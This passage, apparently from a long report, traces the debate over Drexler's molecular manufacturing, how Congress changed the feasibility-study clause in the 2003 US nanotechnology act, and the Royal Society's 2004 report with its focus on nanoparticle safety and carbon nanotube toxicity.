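Richard Jones, a British physicist, made a different objection in his book *Soft Machines* (2004). He agreed that cells are full of nanoscale machines but denied that they support Drexler's case, because they work on different principles. At that scale, in water at room temperature, molecules constantly jostle everything around them, surfaces stick together strongly and liquids behave as if they were very thick. An engineer used to gears and bearings would see these as problems, but cells exploit them. Proteins fold because of the jostling and stickiness, and many molecular motors rely on random motion to move forward, using chemical energy to stop them slipping back.

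Drexler's usual reply to worries about random motion was to make the machine stiff and keep it out of water. A standard formula gives the typical distance by which heat shakes a part out of position:

x = √(kT/s)

Here T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and s is the stiffness of the support that holds the part. At room temperature, kT is about 4 × 10^-21 joules. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, x is about 0.02 nanometres, well within the 0.1 nanometres that Drexler wanted. With a support a hundred times softer, x is 0.2 nanometres, more than the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. Random motion therefore does not rule out Drexler's machines, but they must be much more rigid than most of the machinery in cells.

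Jones doubted that anyone knew how to make such machines, though he did not claim that they would break a law of physics. He asked whether tiny diamond parts would keep their designed shapes, how much energy they would lose to friction, and how a factory with a vacuum inside could take in raw materials without letting in everything else. These objections seem better than the fat fingers one because they concern the machines Drexler actually proposed. They also weaken his favourite evidence, the ribosome, which proves that molecular machines are possible but is little evidence that stiff, dry ones are.

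### Factories without free-living replicators

Phoenix and Drexler published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, their case for desktop factories, in June 2004, weeks before a Royal Society report addressed grey goo. They argued that manufacturers would have no use for small machines that could operate and copy themselves in the natural environment. Such a machine would have to carry its own instructions, find its own fuel and process whatever raw material was available. A factory supplied with purified chemicals and outside instructions would be simpler and more efficient, and it would stop working if someone cut off its supplies.

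Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the grey goo scenario "an obsolete distraction". He wished he had given it a less catchy name and had started earlier to describe a bulky machine with a fan and rubber feet, no more mobile than a desktop printer. He now thought the main danger was that people would deliberately misuse such factories, for example to make weapons.

The paper is convincing about accidents in ordinary manufacturing, but it cannot rule out malice, and Drexler acknowledged that physical law does not forbid runaway replicators. In it he retreated only on the danger of molecular manufacturing, which he still thought was possible.

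By 2003 Drexler's version of molecular manufacturing was already a factory with no roaming replicators, but Smalley kept attacking the "self-replicating mechanical nanobot", a design that Drexler no longer defended. Officials who accepted that nanobots were impossible could easily assume that the factories were impossible too.

### A fight over the boundary of the field

Sociologists use the term "boundary work" for scientists' efforts to persuade the public that their own work is science and a rival's is not. Sarah Kaplan and Joanna Radin, in *Bounding an Emerging Technology* (2011), interpreted the 2003 exchange as boundary work. They gave much of the responsibility to the magazine, arguing that journalists and editors had helped reduce a complicated set of uncertainties to two opposed positions. In *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (2007), Cynthia Selin argued that claims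 about the future helped settle what counted as nanotechnology, and that the word's meaning then shifted from Drexler's distant future towards things researchers could deliver soon.

Much in the letters supports this reading. Smalley had said earlier that fear of nanobots should not stop the NNI, and Baum reported that Smalley thought talk of dangers threatened public support. Smalley ended the exchange by describing a visit to some Texas schools, where nearly half of the 30 best essays by pupils had assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible. He told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children," which has no bearing on the chemistry. Drexler had political aims too, and told readers that failing to develop molecular manufacturing would amount to "unilateral disarmament".

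Still, the two men disagreed about real scientific questions, such as how many reactions a machine could control without a solvent, and it would be a mistake to treat the chemistry as a cover for politics. If the scientist in the 1997 interview was Smalley, he had his finger objections more than two years before Joy's article and before there was an NNI to protect. The threat to funding may explain why he pressed them so hard in public after 2000, but it doesn't explain why he believed them.

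Unlike most scientific disagreements, this one did not move towards an experiment or calculation that both sides accepted as a test. Drexler asked for an independent scientific review, but Smalley ignored the request in his last letter. Neither named a result that would change his mind. The dispute was unresolved when Smalley died in October 2005. By then his opinion carried great weight with the people who ran American nanotechnology, and they could leave out molecular manufacturing without changing the NNI's definition.

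### Feasibility since 2003

Nobody has yet built an assembler or a molecular factory. Joy's 20-year prediction expired in 2020. Freitas and Merkle had suggested a date between 2015 and 2019. They noted that 45 years separated the first hand-operated replicating toy from the first automatic one, and added 45 years to the dates of early experiments in reassembling an amoeba. This was hardly a forecast, and they thought the timing depended more on money than on technical difficulty. Very little money followed, so the missed dates are stronger evidence against the predictions than against the idea. The National Research Council judged in 2006 that theory could not yet determine what such systems would be able to do.

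The clearest progress has been in protein design, the first step of Drexler's 1981 plan. In November 2003, days before the exchange with Smalley appeared, David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported Top7, a designed protein with a shape not known in nature. Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the other half for an AI system that predicts how proteins fold. Drexler was right that people would learn to design proteins. But designed proteins generally fold and work in water, as Smalley and Jones would have expected, and engineers have not used them to build the stiffer, drier machines in the later steps of Drexler's plan.

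Chemists have also made simple machines that work a little like ribosomes. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester reported a molecular ring that moves along a thread, picking up amino acids and joining them in order. The ring took many hours to join a handful, whereas a bacterial ribosome adds several every second. Microscope tips give researchers more direct control. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan pulled single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back by mechanical contact alone. Their tip was not too sticky to release an atom, but they worked at very low temperature and moved one atom at a time.

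Drexler now calls his proposal "atomically precise manufacturing", the name he used in *Radical Abundance* (2013). Open Philanthropy (2015) recorded his view that this is roughly a synonym for "molecular manufacturing". His essays of the 2020s are mostly about AI, and he regards AI's success in protein design as progress along the path he set out in 1981. He also told Open Philanthropy that people should distinguish the capabilities he described in *Engines of Creation* from those in *Nanosystems*. A chemist could reasonably think the free-living assembler in *Engines of Creation* is hopeless and still regard the factory in *Nanosystems* as an open question.

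## The 2003 nanotechnology act and the study of molecular manufacturing

In 2003 Congress came close to ordering the kind of independent review Drexler wanted. The House passed a bill that required a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The law President Bush signed in December instead required a study of "molecular self-assembly," which chemists already knew was possible.

### A request for a review

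The House bill, H.R. 766, was meant to give the NNI a basis in law. Its sponsors introduced it in February 2003 without a feasibility study. A briefing paper for a hearing on 19 March, printed in the House Committee on Science's *H.R. 766, Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), listed the bill's main provisions. They included a review of the programme by the National Academy of Sciences every three years, but nothing on molecular manufacturing.

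The committee held a second hearing on 9 April, which it published as *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, said in her written testimony, *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), that people used "nanotechnology" in two very different ways, and that nanoparticles would affect society only modestly compared with molecular manufacturing. She asked for a "basic feasibility review", in which supporters and critics would present their technical cases to a group of unbiased physicists.

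Peterson argued that the disagreement over feasibility kept people from funding a serious attempt to build the technology and from usefully studying its effects on society. She also thought delay might be dangerous. A project started in 2003 would have to be large, so other countries could watch it, but as laboratory tools improved, smaller groups could do the same work in places that were hard to monitor. She estimated that a well-funded project would take 10 to 15 years but gave no source. Her case for a review did not depend on that timetable, since a finding that the technology was impossible would also have been useful.

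Three weeks later, on 1 May, Representative David Wu of Oregon proposed an amendment requiring a feasibility study. The committee accepted it by voice vote, according to the House Committee on Science's report on the bill, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003). Peterson's testimony probably prompted the amendment, although the report does not include Wu's reasons. The House passed the bill 405 to 19 on 7 May, according to NIH's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*. That margin is weak evidence of support for the study, because the study was only one clause in a bill about research funding.

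### One clause in three texts

Wu's study appears in section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003). The reviewers would have had three years to do four things:

- examine the current state of the technology;
- identify the main scientific and technical barriers;
- review existing and planned research that might help;
- develop a consensus, as far as possible, on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible.

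If they decided that it was, they would also have had to estimate when it might reach commercial scale and recommend a research agenda.

The bill did not define "molecular manufacturing". Its description of the study's purpose mentioned only "the manufacture of materials and devices at the molecular scale", which many chemical companies could already claim to do. The heading and the four tasks made it fairly clear that Wu meant Drexler's proposal, but a reluctant committee could have read the clause differently.

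Senator Ron Wyden, also of Oregon, had introduced a separate bill in January, the U.S. Senate's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003). Neither his version nor the Senate commerce committee's revision contained a feasibility study. But the bill defined nanotechnology as building large structures "atom-by-atom", with their molecules organised in fundamentally new ways, which was closer to Drexler's meaning than the House definition was. Most of the wording matched a sentence in the NNI's own implementation plan that Peterson had quoted to the House committee as a description of molecular manufacturing.

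The Senate bill would have authorised $4.7 billion over five years for nanotechnology. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation plainly did not read the bill literally, because its report, *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), gave stain-resistant fabric and self-cleaning windows as examples of nanotechnology already on sale. A literal reading would have covered only a technology that nobody had, and not existing products such as sunscreen. The report also mentioned fears of grey goo.

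On 18 November the Senate replaced its committee's text with a new version and passed it. The House accepted that version two days later, and it became the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003). Section 5 required a "one-time study" of whether "molecular self-assembly" was a feasible way to make materials and devices at the molecular scale. The drafters kept the end of Wu's sentence but inserted "molecular self-assembly for" before it. They also removed his heading and all four tasks, so the reviewers no longer had to seek a consensus, estimate a date or recommend a research agenda.

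| Text | Definition of nanotechnology | Feasibility study | Safety study |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 2003 | Creating materials, devices and systems at the atomic and molecular level | Molecular manufacturing, within three years | "Safe nanotechnology", within six years |
| Senate bill, September 2003 | Working "atom-by-atom" to create large structures | None | None |
| Act, December 2003 | Understanding, measuring, manipulating and manufacturing at the atomic, molecular and supramolecular levels | Molecular self-assembly, in the first three-yearly review | "Responsible development", in the same review |

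The act's definition has no size range, unlike the one the NNI uses. It drops "atom-by-atom" and adds "supramolecular", a term for groups of molecules held together by forces weaker than the bonds inside each molecule. During the Senate debate (Congressional Record, 2003), Wyden and Senator Ted Stevens said that the bill also covered work combining nanotechnology with biotechnology. Stevens said the sponsors had not listed specific research areas because they did not want to be too restrictive. Molecular manufacturing still fits this definition, so the definition does not explain why Congress changed the subject of the study.

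### Why self-assembly is a different question

In self-assembly, molecules move randomly, usually in a liquid, until those with matching shapes or charges stick together. The molecules' structure determines what they build, and no machine puts them in place. Soap molecules form tiny spheres in water this way, and fatty molecules form the membranes around cells. In 1955 Heinz Fraenkel-Conrat and Robley Williams, at the University of California, Berkeley, mixed the separated protein and genetic material of the tobacco mosaic virus and obtained infectious virus particles. By the 1980s chemists were making films one molecule thick by letting sulphur compounds arrange themselves on gold.

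An assembler would put each molecule in place, so a manufacturer could make different products from the same molecules by changing the assembler's instructions. A chemist relying on self-assembly generally has to redesign the molecules to make a different product. Proof that self-assembly works is therefore not evidence that an assembler would work.

The act's question had some substance. Nobody knew in 2003 how complicated a device people could make by self-assembly, and the answer mattered to chip makers. It also mattered a little to Drexler, whose 1981 plan began with proteins that fold themselves into shape. But Smalley and Drexler both accepted that self-assembly was possible, so the study could not settle their disagreement.

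### Who changed the clause

The change happened between 15 September, when the Senate committee's text had no feasibility study, and 18 November, when a new version included one on self-assembly. During that time, senators and leaders of the House science committee negotiated a joint text. Several senators thanked one another for this work in the Congressional Record, but none of those who spoke mentioned the study or explained its wording.

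Supporters of molecular manufacturing protested, and many suspected the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association. The Alliance's executive director, Mark Modzelewski, reportedly said that neither Congress nor the White House was interested in studying Drexler's ideas. The law professor Lawrence Lessig suggested a broader motive in *Wired* in 2004, much as Drexler did: people who wanted funding for nanotechnology had a reason to dismiss its dangerous forms as science fiction.

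There is little public evidence of lobbying. Wyden told the Senate that members of the nanotechnology industry, including the Alliance, supported the new text. This shows that the Alliance liked the bill as a whole, which is unsurprising since it authorised about $3.7 billion over four years, but not that the Alliance wrote or requested this clause. Modzelewski's explanation is also incomplete, because a general lack of interest would explain dropping the study, as the Senate bill had done, but not keeping a study and changing its subject.

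The change was probably deliberate. The negotiators also removed "molecular manufacturing" from the House bill's list of topics for a separate safety study, but they left "self-replicating nanoscale machines" in that list. Someone trying to keep frightening ideas out of the law would surely have removed those machines first. The edits fit better with an objection to treating molecular manufacturing as a practical goal, although the House negotiators may have insisted on keeping the reference to self-replication. Or a staff member may have thought "self-assembly" was the respectable scientific name for molecular manufacturing.

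Senator John Sununu also objected that the bill required too many overlapping reports and overemphasized dangers he considered "remote and avoidable". His objections may explain why both studies became one-time parts of a review that was already due, but they do not explain why the subject changed. Smalley's exchange with Drexler cannot explain it either, because it was published in December, after both houses had voted. Smalley's 2001 attack on assemblers could have had some influence, but nothing in the record shows that it did.

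### Self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence

Representative Brad Sherman of California proposed the safety study on the same day as Wu's amendment. The House version covered self-replicating machines and their release into the environment, the distribution of molecular manufacturing, encryption, defensive technologies, "human brain extenders" and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI. The final act kept most of this list, but replaced "safe" with "responsible" and "human brain extenders" with the enhancement of human intelligence. The House version would have allowed six years, but the act made both studies part of a review due by 10 June 2005, 18 months after the president signed it.

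Another section of the act required the programme to consider ethical and social concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology to develop AI "which exceeds human capacity". This requirement also grew out of an amendment by Sherman, whose milder original wording referred to "non-human intelligence". The inventor Ray Kurzweil, author of *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, had testified in April. The House Committee on Science wrote that research on ethics should deal with machines more intelligent than the average person, and with "molecular assembly technologies". The committee rejected a proposal by Sherman and Representative Chris Bell to reserve at least 5 per cent of the money for research on social and ethical implications.

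Although these provisions named self-replicating machines and AI, they led to research rather than rules, and Congress made no agency responsible for either technology. In 2005 the NSF funded two large centres for the study of nanotechnology in society, at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. When the National Research Council's 2006 review discussed responsible development, it concentrated on health and environmental effects, on which it found too little published research. It did not propose standards for self-replicating machines or AI.

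### What the 2006 review concluded

The National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academy of Sciences, missed the deadline and published *A Matter of Size* in 2006. Its committee first answered the question in the act, finding that self-assembly was feasible for simple materials and devices. It found that self-assembly alone was unlikely to be enough for complex products made in large quantities, because the chance of error grows with the number of parts.

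A simple model shows why. If each part joins correctly with probability p, and nothing corrects mistakes, the chance that an object with n parts has no errors is

P = pⁿ

If each part has a 99.9 per cent chance of being placed correctly, about 90 per cent of objects with 100 parts would be perfect, but only about 1 in 22,000 objects with 10,000 parts would be. The same calculation would apply to Drexler's machines. Real molecules often form with fewer errors than this because a badly fitting part tends to come loose again, as happens when a crystal grows slowly.

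The committee then went beyond the wording of the act. It thought Congress might also be interested in Drexler's proposal, so it heard from Drexler and other advocates and assessed the subject under the name "site-specific chemistry for large-scale manufacturing". This name is more exact than "molecular manufacturing", but few people looking for an official view of Drexler's work would have thought to search for it.

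The committee judged that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions the machines could carry out, how fast and efficiently they would work, or how many errors they would make, but it did not declare molecular manufacturing impossible. It could not identify the best line of research. It recommended funding researchers who could produce "experimental demonstrations" that connected with theoretical models and helped guide the long-term vision. It did not specify which reactions the researchers should try first or what result would count as failure.

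This was a fair reading of the evidence, and neither side got the verdict it wanted. The committee had not endorsed Smalley's claim that molecular manufacturing was impossible, though it had found little experimental support for Drexler's claims. The protesters of 2003 had feared that the new wording would exclude molecular manufacturing from the review altogether, but it did not. However, the committee was not required to seek a consensus or draw up a research agenda, and it did neither.

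### Experiments and roadmaps after 2006

The agencies did not create a dedicated programme in response. The next attempt at a research agenda came from outside the NNI. In 2007 the Foresight Institute and Battelle, a non-profit that helps to run several national laboratories, published a technology roadmap called *Productive Nanosystems*. The title, yet another name for molecular manufacturing, referred to nanoscale systems that make atomically precise structures under the control of a program. The roadmap described two main routes to such systems, one using biological molecules such as DNA and proteins, the other using microscope tips. It did much of what Wu's third task and research agenda would have required, but advocates of the technology had led the work, so sceptics gave it less weight than they would have given a National Academy study.

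Some public money did go to related experiments. In 2008 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds high-risk military research, and a Texas state fund backed a project led by Zyvex Labs. Its researchers used a scanning tunnelling microscope to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, so that new atoms would attach only in the gaps. This method controls the pattern very finely, but the microscope's tip does not place the new atoms, and the method falls short of a general-purpose assembler.

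The most direct test took place in Britain, where a research council gave Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, more than £1.5 million in 2008 to try reactions of the kind Freitas and Merkle had proposed for building diamond. Moriarty had publicly criticised the idea of molecular manufacturing, which made him a good person to test it. In 2011 his group reported flipping pairs of atoms on a silicon surface using only the mechanical force of a tip. The result advanced mechanical control but fell well short of building a diamond structure.

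In 2015 the US Department of Energy held a workshop on "atomically precise manufacturing", the name Drexler by then preferred for molecular manufacturing. The department later funded a handful of projects under that name, including work at the University of Texas at Dallas on making scanning tunnelling microscopes faster. Federal officials could by then discuss the subject openly, which suggests that the new name had helped. The funding was still tiny compared with the NNI's budget, and most of the work was on better tools for placing or removing atoms on surfaces.

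Open Philanthropy examined molecular manufacturing in 2015, when it was looking for neglected risks that a donor might help reduce. It thought the technology could be dangerous but was unlikely to be developed soon without a very large effort. The people it interviewed also thought a sudden advance would be very unlikely to surprise anyone following the field closely, unless it came from a large secret project. The investigation was brief and relied largely on interviews, so it is better evidence of what informed people believed than of what is physically possible.

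### What the missing study would have been worth

The study would have been cheap. In a letter printed by the House Committee on Science, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that all the outside advice and studies in the House bill would cost an average of about $700,000 a year. The act authorised more than a thousand times as much, about $810 million, for research in 2005 alone.

If molecular manufacturing was many decades away, which now looks more likely than Peterson's estimate, Congress lost little by changing the clause. A fuller study would probably also have concluded that nobody could predict what the machines would be able to do. The main loss was scientific, because reviewers who had to seek a consensus might have got Drexler and his critics to agree on a few decisive experiments, which they never did in their letters. Researchers could then have started work like Moriarty's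 several years earlier. But an official study might also have encouraged public alarm or given credibility to bad investments.

If Peterson's timetable had been right, the technology could have arrived between 2013 and 2018. The House bill would have given the government a verdict on feasibility by the end of 2006 and a study of safety measures by the end of 2009, leaving at least three years to act on them. Under the act, the government learned in 2006 that the experts could not tell whether the technology was feasible, and it had no plan to ask them again. Even someone who gave her estimate a 1 per cent chance of being right could reasonably have thought a study worth the money.

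The House bill had the same weakness, because it too required only one study. Answers about feasibility change as experiments succeed or fail, and Open Philanthropy's reassurance about surprises depends on someone watching the field. Congress had already arranged for the National Research Council to review the NNI every three years, and it could have added the feasibility question to each review for very little extra money.

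## The Royal Society's 2004 report and the focus on nanoparticle safety

While Congress was changing the subject of its feasibility study, two British academies were examining nanotechnology as a whole. They concluded that the urgent risks came from very small particles and put self-replicating machines in a short annex. Separating molecular manufacturing from nanoscale technology was most likely to help governance in Britain, because experts there made the separation openly and then gave the government detailed advice about particles.

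### Why the government asked

In June 2003 Lord Sainsbury, the science minister, asked the Royal Society (Britain's national academy of science) and the Royal Academy of Engineering to carry out the study. According to Hansard (2005), the official record of Parliament, he wanted a summary of current knowledge, a list of likely applications with dates, and an account of any health, environmental, ethical or social problems.

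Nanotechnology had just had several months of bad publicity. In January 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, had called for a moratorium on new manufactured nanomaterials, and in April newspapers reported that the Prince of Wales was worried about grey goo. The prince later wrote that he had never used the expression. Corporate Watch (2004), another campaign group, claimed that Sainsbury had already decided nanotechnology raised no special problems for society and wanted eminent scientists to declare it safe. This is a hostile reading of his motives, and if it was right, the plan failed, as Corporate Watch pointed out.

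Ann Dowling, an engineer at Cambridge, chaired the working group. Its members included a philosopher, an environmental campaigner and a specialist in lung disease, as well as nanoscale researchers.

### Free particles and fixed ones

The two academies published the Royal Society report *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* in July 2004. They defined nanoscience as the study of matter at scales where its properties differ significantly from those at larger scales, and nanotechnologies as making and using structures by controlling their shape and size at the nanometre scale. The second definition, like the NNI's, requires much less control than Drexler had in mind.

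The report used the plural "nanotechnologies" deliberately. The Council for Science and Technology, the government's main scientific advisory body, explained why in *Nanosciences and Nanotechnologies* (2007), its review of what ministers had done about the report. It said that the technologies had only their tiny dimensions in common and that regulating them as if they were uniform would be a mistake. The council used the academies' size range, from about 0.2 nanometres to 100 nanometres.

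The academies then distinguished free particles from fixed ones. Carbon nanotubes in a tennis racket are fixed, because the surrounding material holds them in place, whereas the titanium dioxide particles in sun cream are free. Fixed particles can become free during manufacture or as the product wears out. Free nanoparticles are not new, since a cubic metre of ordinary air contains between ten thousand and a billion of them. Almost all the academies' concern was about deliberately manufactured particles that could get into lungs, skin or rivers. The Royal Society called nanoparticles "one small area of nanotechnologies".

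### A short annex on self-replicating machines

The annex on self-replicating machines filled at most two pages at the end of a report of more than 100. The academies had found no evidence in peer-reviewed journals that such machines were possible, and no interest in developing them among mainstream scientists or companies. They argued that nobody knew how to build a mechanical device of any size that could copy itself unaided, let alone one too small to see. They also noted that Drexler had withdrawn his warning about grey goo.

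These were good reasons for a minister not to worry about grey goo in 2004. They are much weaker grounds for dismissing molecular manufacturing, because the annex, like Smalley, dealt with free-roaming robots, not desktop factories. The lack of published research also partly reflected a lack of funding. Elsewhere in the report, the academies said that placing atoms one at a time with a microscope tip was far too laborious for industry, which is still true.

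The academies' last recommendation could have covered the gap. They asked the government to set up a group to look for problems with emerging technologies early. According to the Council for Science and Technology, the government's Horizon Scanning Centre had spent a good deal of time on the future of nanotechnology by 2007, but none of the nine scientific committees advising on the technology's risks had approached the centre.

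### New substances and old ones

The academies made 21 recommendations, and the most important for regulation was that the law should treat a chemical in nanoparticle form as a new substance. European rules at the time required companies to test new chemicals before selling them, but required far less for chemicals already on the market before 1981. Zinc oxide was legally an old chemical, even when a manufacturer made the grains smaller.

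Smaller grains can behave differently because reactions happen at surfaces. For spherical particles, the surface area of each gram is

A = 6/(ρd)

Here ρ is the material's density and d is the particle diameter. A gram of titanium dioxide in spheres 300 nanometres across, about the size used in white paint, has a surface area of roughly 5 square metres. In spheres 30 nanometres across, it has about 48 square metres. A safety limit set in grams may therefore be too lax for the finer powder.

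The government replied in February 2005. It accepted that people should limit their exposure to free nanoparticles until scientists understood them better, but it declined several of the specific proposals.

| What the academies recommended | What the government had done by March 2007 |
|---|---|
| A dedicated centre for research on nanoparticle safety, with £5–6 million a year for ten years | Declined to fund the centre and set up a coordinating group with no money to award |
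| Treating chemicals in nanoparticle form as new substances | Declined to change the existing rules and waited for new European ones |
| No use of free nanoparticles to clean up polluted land until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks | Persuaded companies to hold back, and knew of no releases |
| A research programme on social and ethical issues | Left the subject to the research councils |
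| Public dialogue | Supported several projects |
| Independent reviews after two and five years | Agreed, and asked the Council for Science and Technology to carry them out |

Richard Jones, the physicist who had criticised Drexler's designs, called the response a missed opportunity in *Nanotechnology uncertainties and (missed) opportunities*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. Robert May, president of the Royal Society, warned that Britain would squander its lead if it failed to fund safety research properly, BioEd Online reported. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering's *Response to CST two-year review of progress on Government actions* (2006) still expressed "disappointment and concern".

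Ministers had a reasonable excuse on new substances, because the European Union was about to replace the existing chemical rules and a British change might not have lasted long. But the replacement regulation, REACH, adopted in December 2006, had the same gap. It treated most nanomaterials like the same chemical in bulk, and companies had to register only chemicals they made or imported at a rate of at least a tonne a year. European legislators took more than a decade to deal with the problem.

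### Money for safety research

The Council for Science and Technology found that the government had spent only about £3 million in five years on the toxicology and the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials. That is about £600,000 a year, roughly a ninth of what the academies had asked for. The comparison is a little unfair, since about half of those five years came before the academies' report, but the council found no larger programme planned. Meanwhile, the main public funder of physical science and engineering was awarding £40 million a year for nanotechnology research, and the trade department was spending £90 million over six years to help companies commercialise the technology.

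About £10 million more had gone to methods of measuring nanoparticles. This was useful because studying how much of a particle workers inhale requires an instrument that can detect it. But by 2007 the council thought that industry would pay for most further work on measurement and that toxicology needed the money more.

The council blamed the funding method. Ministers had relied on academics to propose safety studies and compete for grants, but reviewers reward original ideas, and basic toxicology is often routine. The recommended programme would have cost about 6 per cent of the £90 million the government spent on nanotechnology in 2004, so ministers could have afforded it by moving a little money from other projects.

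In September 2006 the government also asked companies to report voluntarily what they knew about the nanomaterials they handled. Three organisations did so in the first quarter, and the scheme had received only 13 submissions when it ended two years later. The council had suggested making reports compulsory as a last resort if too few came in, but ministers did not do so.

In the United States, the size of the safety budget depended on which projects officials counted as risk research. The government put its spending on nanotechnology risk research in 2005 at $38.5 million. Andrew Maynard, chief science adviser to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies in Washington, reviewed the projects in 2006 and found only about $11 million of work that was highly relevant to risk. The NNI agencies' figure had passed $100 million a year by 2012. Some of that rise was surely real, but the official totals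 are a poor guide to how much, because Maynard had found less than a third of the 2005 total highly relevant.

### Long nanotubes in mice

The academies had singled out carbon nanotubes, thin tubes of carbon that can be thousands of times longer than they are wide, because the tubes resemble asbestos fibres. Immune cells can swallow a short asbestos fibre and carry it away, but they cannot close around one longer than about 15 to 20 micrometres, and their failed attempts cause lasting inflammation.

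In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh tested whether carbon nanotubes behave like asbestos. According to National Geographic's *Carbon nanotubes could behave like asbestos*, they injected low doses of four nanotube samples, two long and two short, and of long and short asbestos into the abdominal cavities of mice. The abdominal cavity is lined with the same kind of tissue that surrounds the lungs, and asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer of that tissue. The researchers washed out each cavity to look for immune cells and proteins, and examined the lining for granulomas, small lumps that form when immune cells gather around something they cannot remove.

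Science News' *Asbestos-like nanotubes* reports that long nanotubes and long asbestos both caused inflammation and granulomas, while short asbestos and short or tangled nanotubes did not. The comparison among nanotubes is the most useful part of the experiment, because the harmful and harmless ones were all carbon and differed mainly in shape.

It was a small pilot study and did not show that nanotubes cause cancer. The researchers injected the fibres, so they did not test whether a worker could breathe in enough long nanotubes for them to reach the lining of the lungs. Later evidence justified some of the worry. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified one type of long, stiff nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans, but it found too little evidence to classify the others.

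A limit of 100 nanometres can help a regulator choose which materials to examine, but this result shows that it is a poor proxy for danger. Long and short nanotubes both count as nanomaterials because both are thin enough, yet the long ones were harmful because of their length, which was around 150 times the limit. The Council for Science and Technology reported that gold particles remain non-toxic far below 100 nanometres and may become harmful at about 2 nanometres, when they are small enough to bind to DNA.

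Product names were even less reliable. In March 2006 about 100 people in Germany fell ill after using a sealant spray called Magic-Nano, but investigators found that it contained no nanoparticles. The harm came from inhaling the aerosol, and the same product in a pump bottle had caused no reported problems. Samsung advertised a washing machine as using silver nanoparticles, but British regulators concluded that it released silver ions, which are single charged atoms, and that the ordinary rules on biocides applied.

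### Did the separation help?

The academies could ask precise questions about particles, such as whether nanotubes act like asbestos, and toxicologists could answer them within a few years. Nobody could have designed a comparable experiment on assemblers. A report that covered both risks at equal length would probably have been vaguer about particles and attracted more headlines about grey goo.

But much of the benefit came from distinctions that had nothing to do with Drexler. Chips and sun cream are both nanoscale technology, but a regulator needs to treat them differently because only sun cream puts free particles on people's skin. The separation also didn't stop Greenpeace and the Soil Association from calling for a moratorium, which they thought a precautionary approach to nanoparticles required. The council disagreed because it saw no serious reason to expect global or irreversible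 harm.

Separating the two subjects also did not produce the money for safety research, which lost out to commercial research that had nothing to do with assemblers. The British record therefore supports the claim that the separation helped experts give good advice, but gives little support to the stronger claim that it made the government act on that advice. It also suggests that the report could have included a somewhat longer and better annex on molecular manufacturing with almost no harm to the work on particles.

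### Nordmann and Roache on remote futures

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, argued in *If and Then* (2007) that ethicists were giving too much attention to remote possibilities. He described a common argument in which a writer starts with something that might happen, such as implants that greatly improve human memory, and says that if we get them, we must decide who may use them. The reader then worries about the decision and forgets that the implants are only a possibility. Nordmann thought ethical concern was scarce, so directing it at incredible futures would leave less for technologies that already existed.

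Rebecca Roache, then at Oxford, replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that ethicists should instead choose their subjects by how much value is at stake. She argued that an unlikely event can matter more than a likely one if it would be much worse. She added that a rule against speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance until it was too late to be useful.

Their disagreement depends partly on how much studying each risk would reduce it. Suppose a technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10 million people. That is 10,000 expected deaths, ten times as many as from a present hazard that is certain to kill 1,000. But if early study would remove only 1 per cent of the remote risk, it would save 100 lives on average, while research that halved the present hazard would save 500. Roache's principle is sound, but it doesn't show that remote risks should usually get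 priority.

Nordmann's claim that speculation takes attention away from present problems doesn't fit the British case well. Public alarm about grey goo helped prompt the study that put nanoparticle safety on the agenda, so speculation drew attention to a present problem. His claim is stronger when applied to how ethicists and the public use their time. In 2008, for example, the researchers who ran the American National Citizens' Technology Forum asked 74 people at six sites to deliberate about human enhancement, much of which was speculative, when they could have asked about products already on sale.

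The absence of a disaster does not refute Roache, since there could still have been a small chance of one. Her argument works best for cheap precautions, such as the feasibility study in the House bill. A large research programme on the ethics of assemblers would have been much harder to defend.

### Public engagement

Maynard and other scholars of nanotechnology have argued that the field's main achievement was its habit of bringing toxicologists, social scientists, companies and campaigners into the same discussions before their positions became fixed. They consider this more important than the work on particular hazards. Maynard and Sean Dudley, both at Arizona State University, made this case in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2023 and urged AI developers to learn from it.

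In 2005 Greenpeace, the *Guardian* and two universities organised a citizens' jury in West Yorkshire, at which members of the public questioned expert witnesses and made recommendations. In 2009 the Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark?* looked back at the academies' report after five years, with a foreword by Maynard. Its 28 contributions came from investors, unions and consumer groups as well as scientists, according to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *5 years on*.

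It is harder to show that engagement changed decisions. The Council for Science and Technology praised several of the British projects but concluded that future ones needed better links with policymakers and had to produce information policymakers could use. A later project had such a link. In 2008 the research council for engineering and physical science held public discussions about nanotechnology in medicine before choosing the subject of a large funding call, and took the participants' preferences into account.

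Engagement also reached few people directly. In an American poll that year, about half of adults had heard nothing at all about nanotechnology. Many people therefore had no opinion to change, so the lack of a public backlash is weak evidence that engagement had won their trust.

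## Legal definitions of nanomaterials in Europe and the United States

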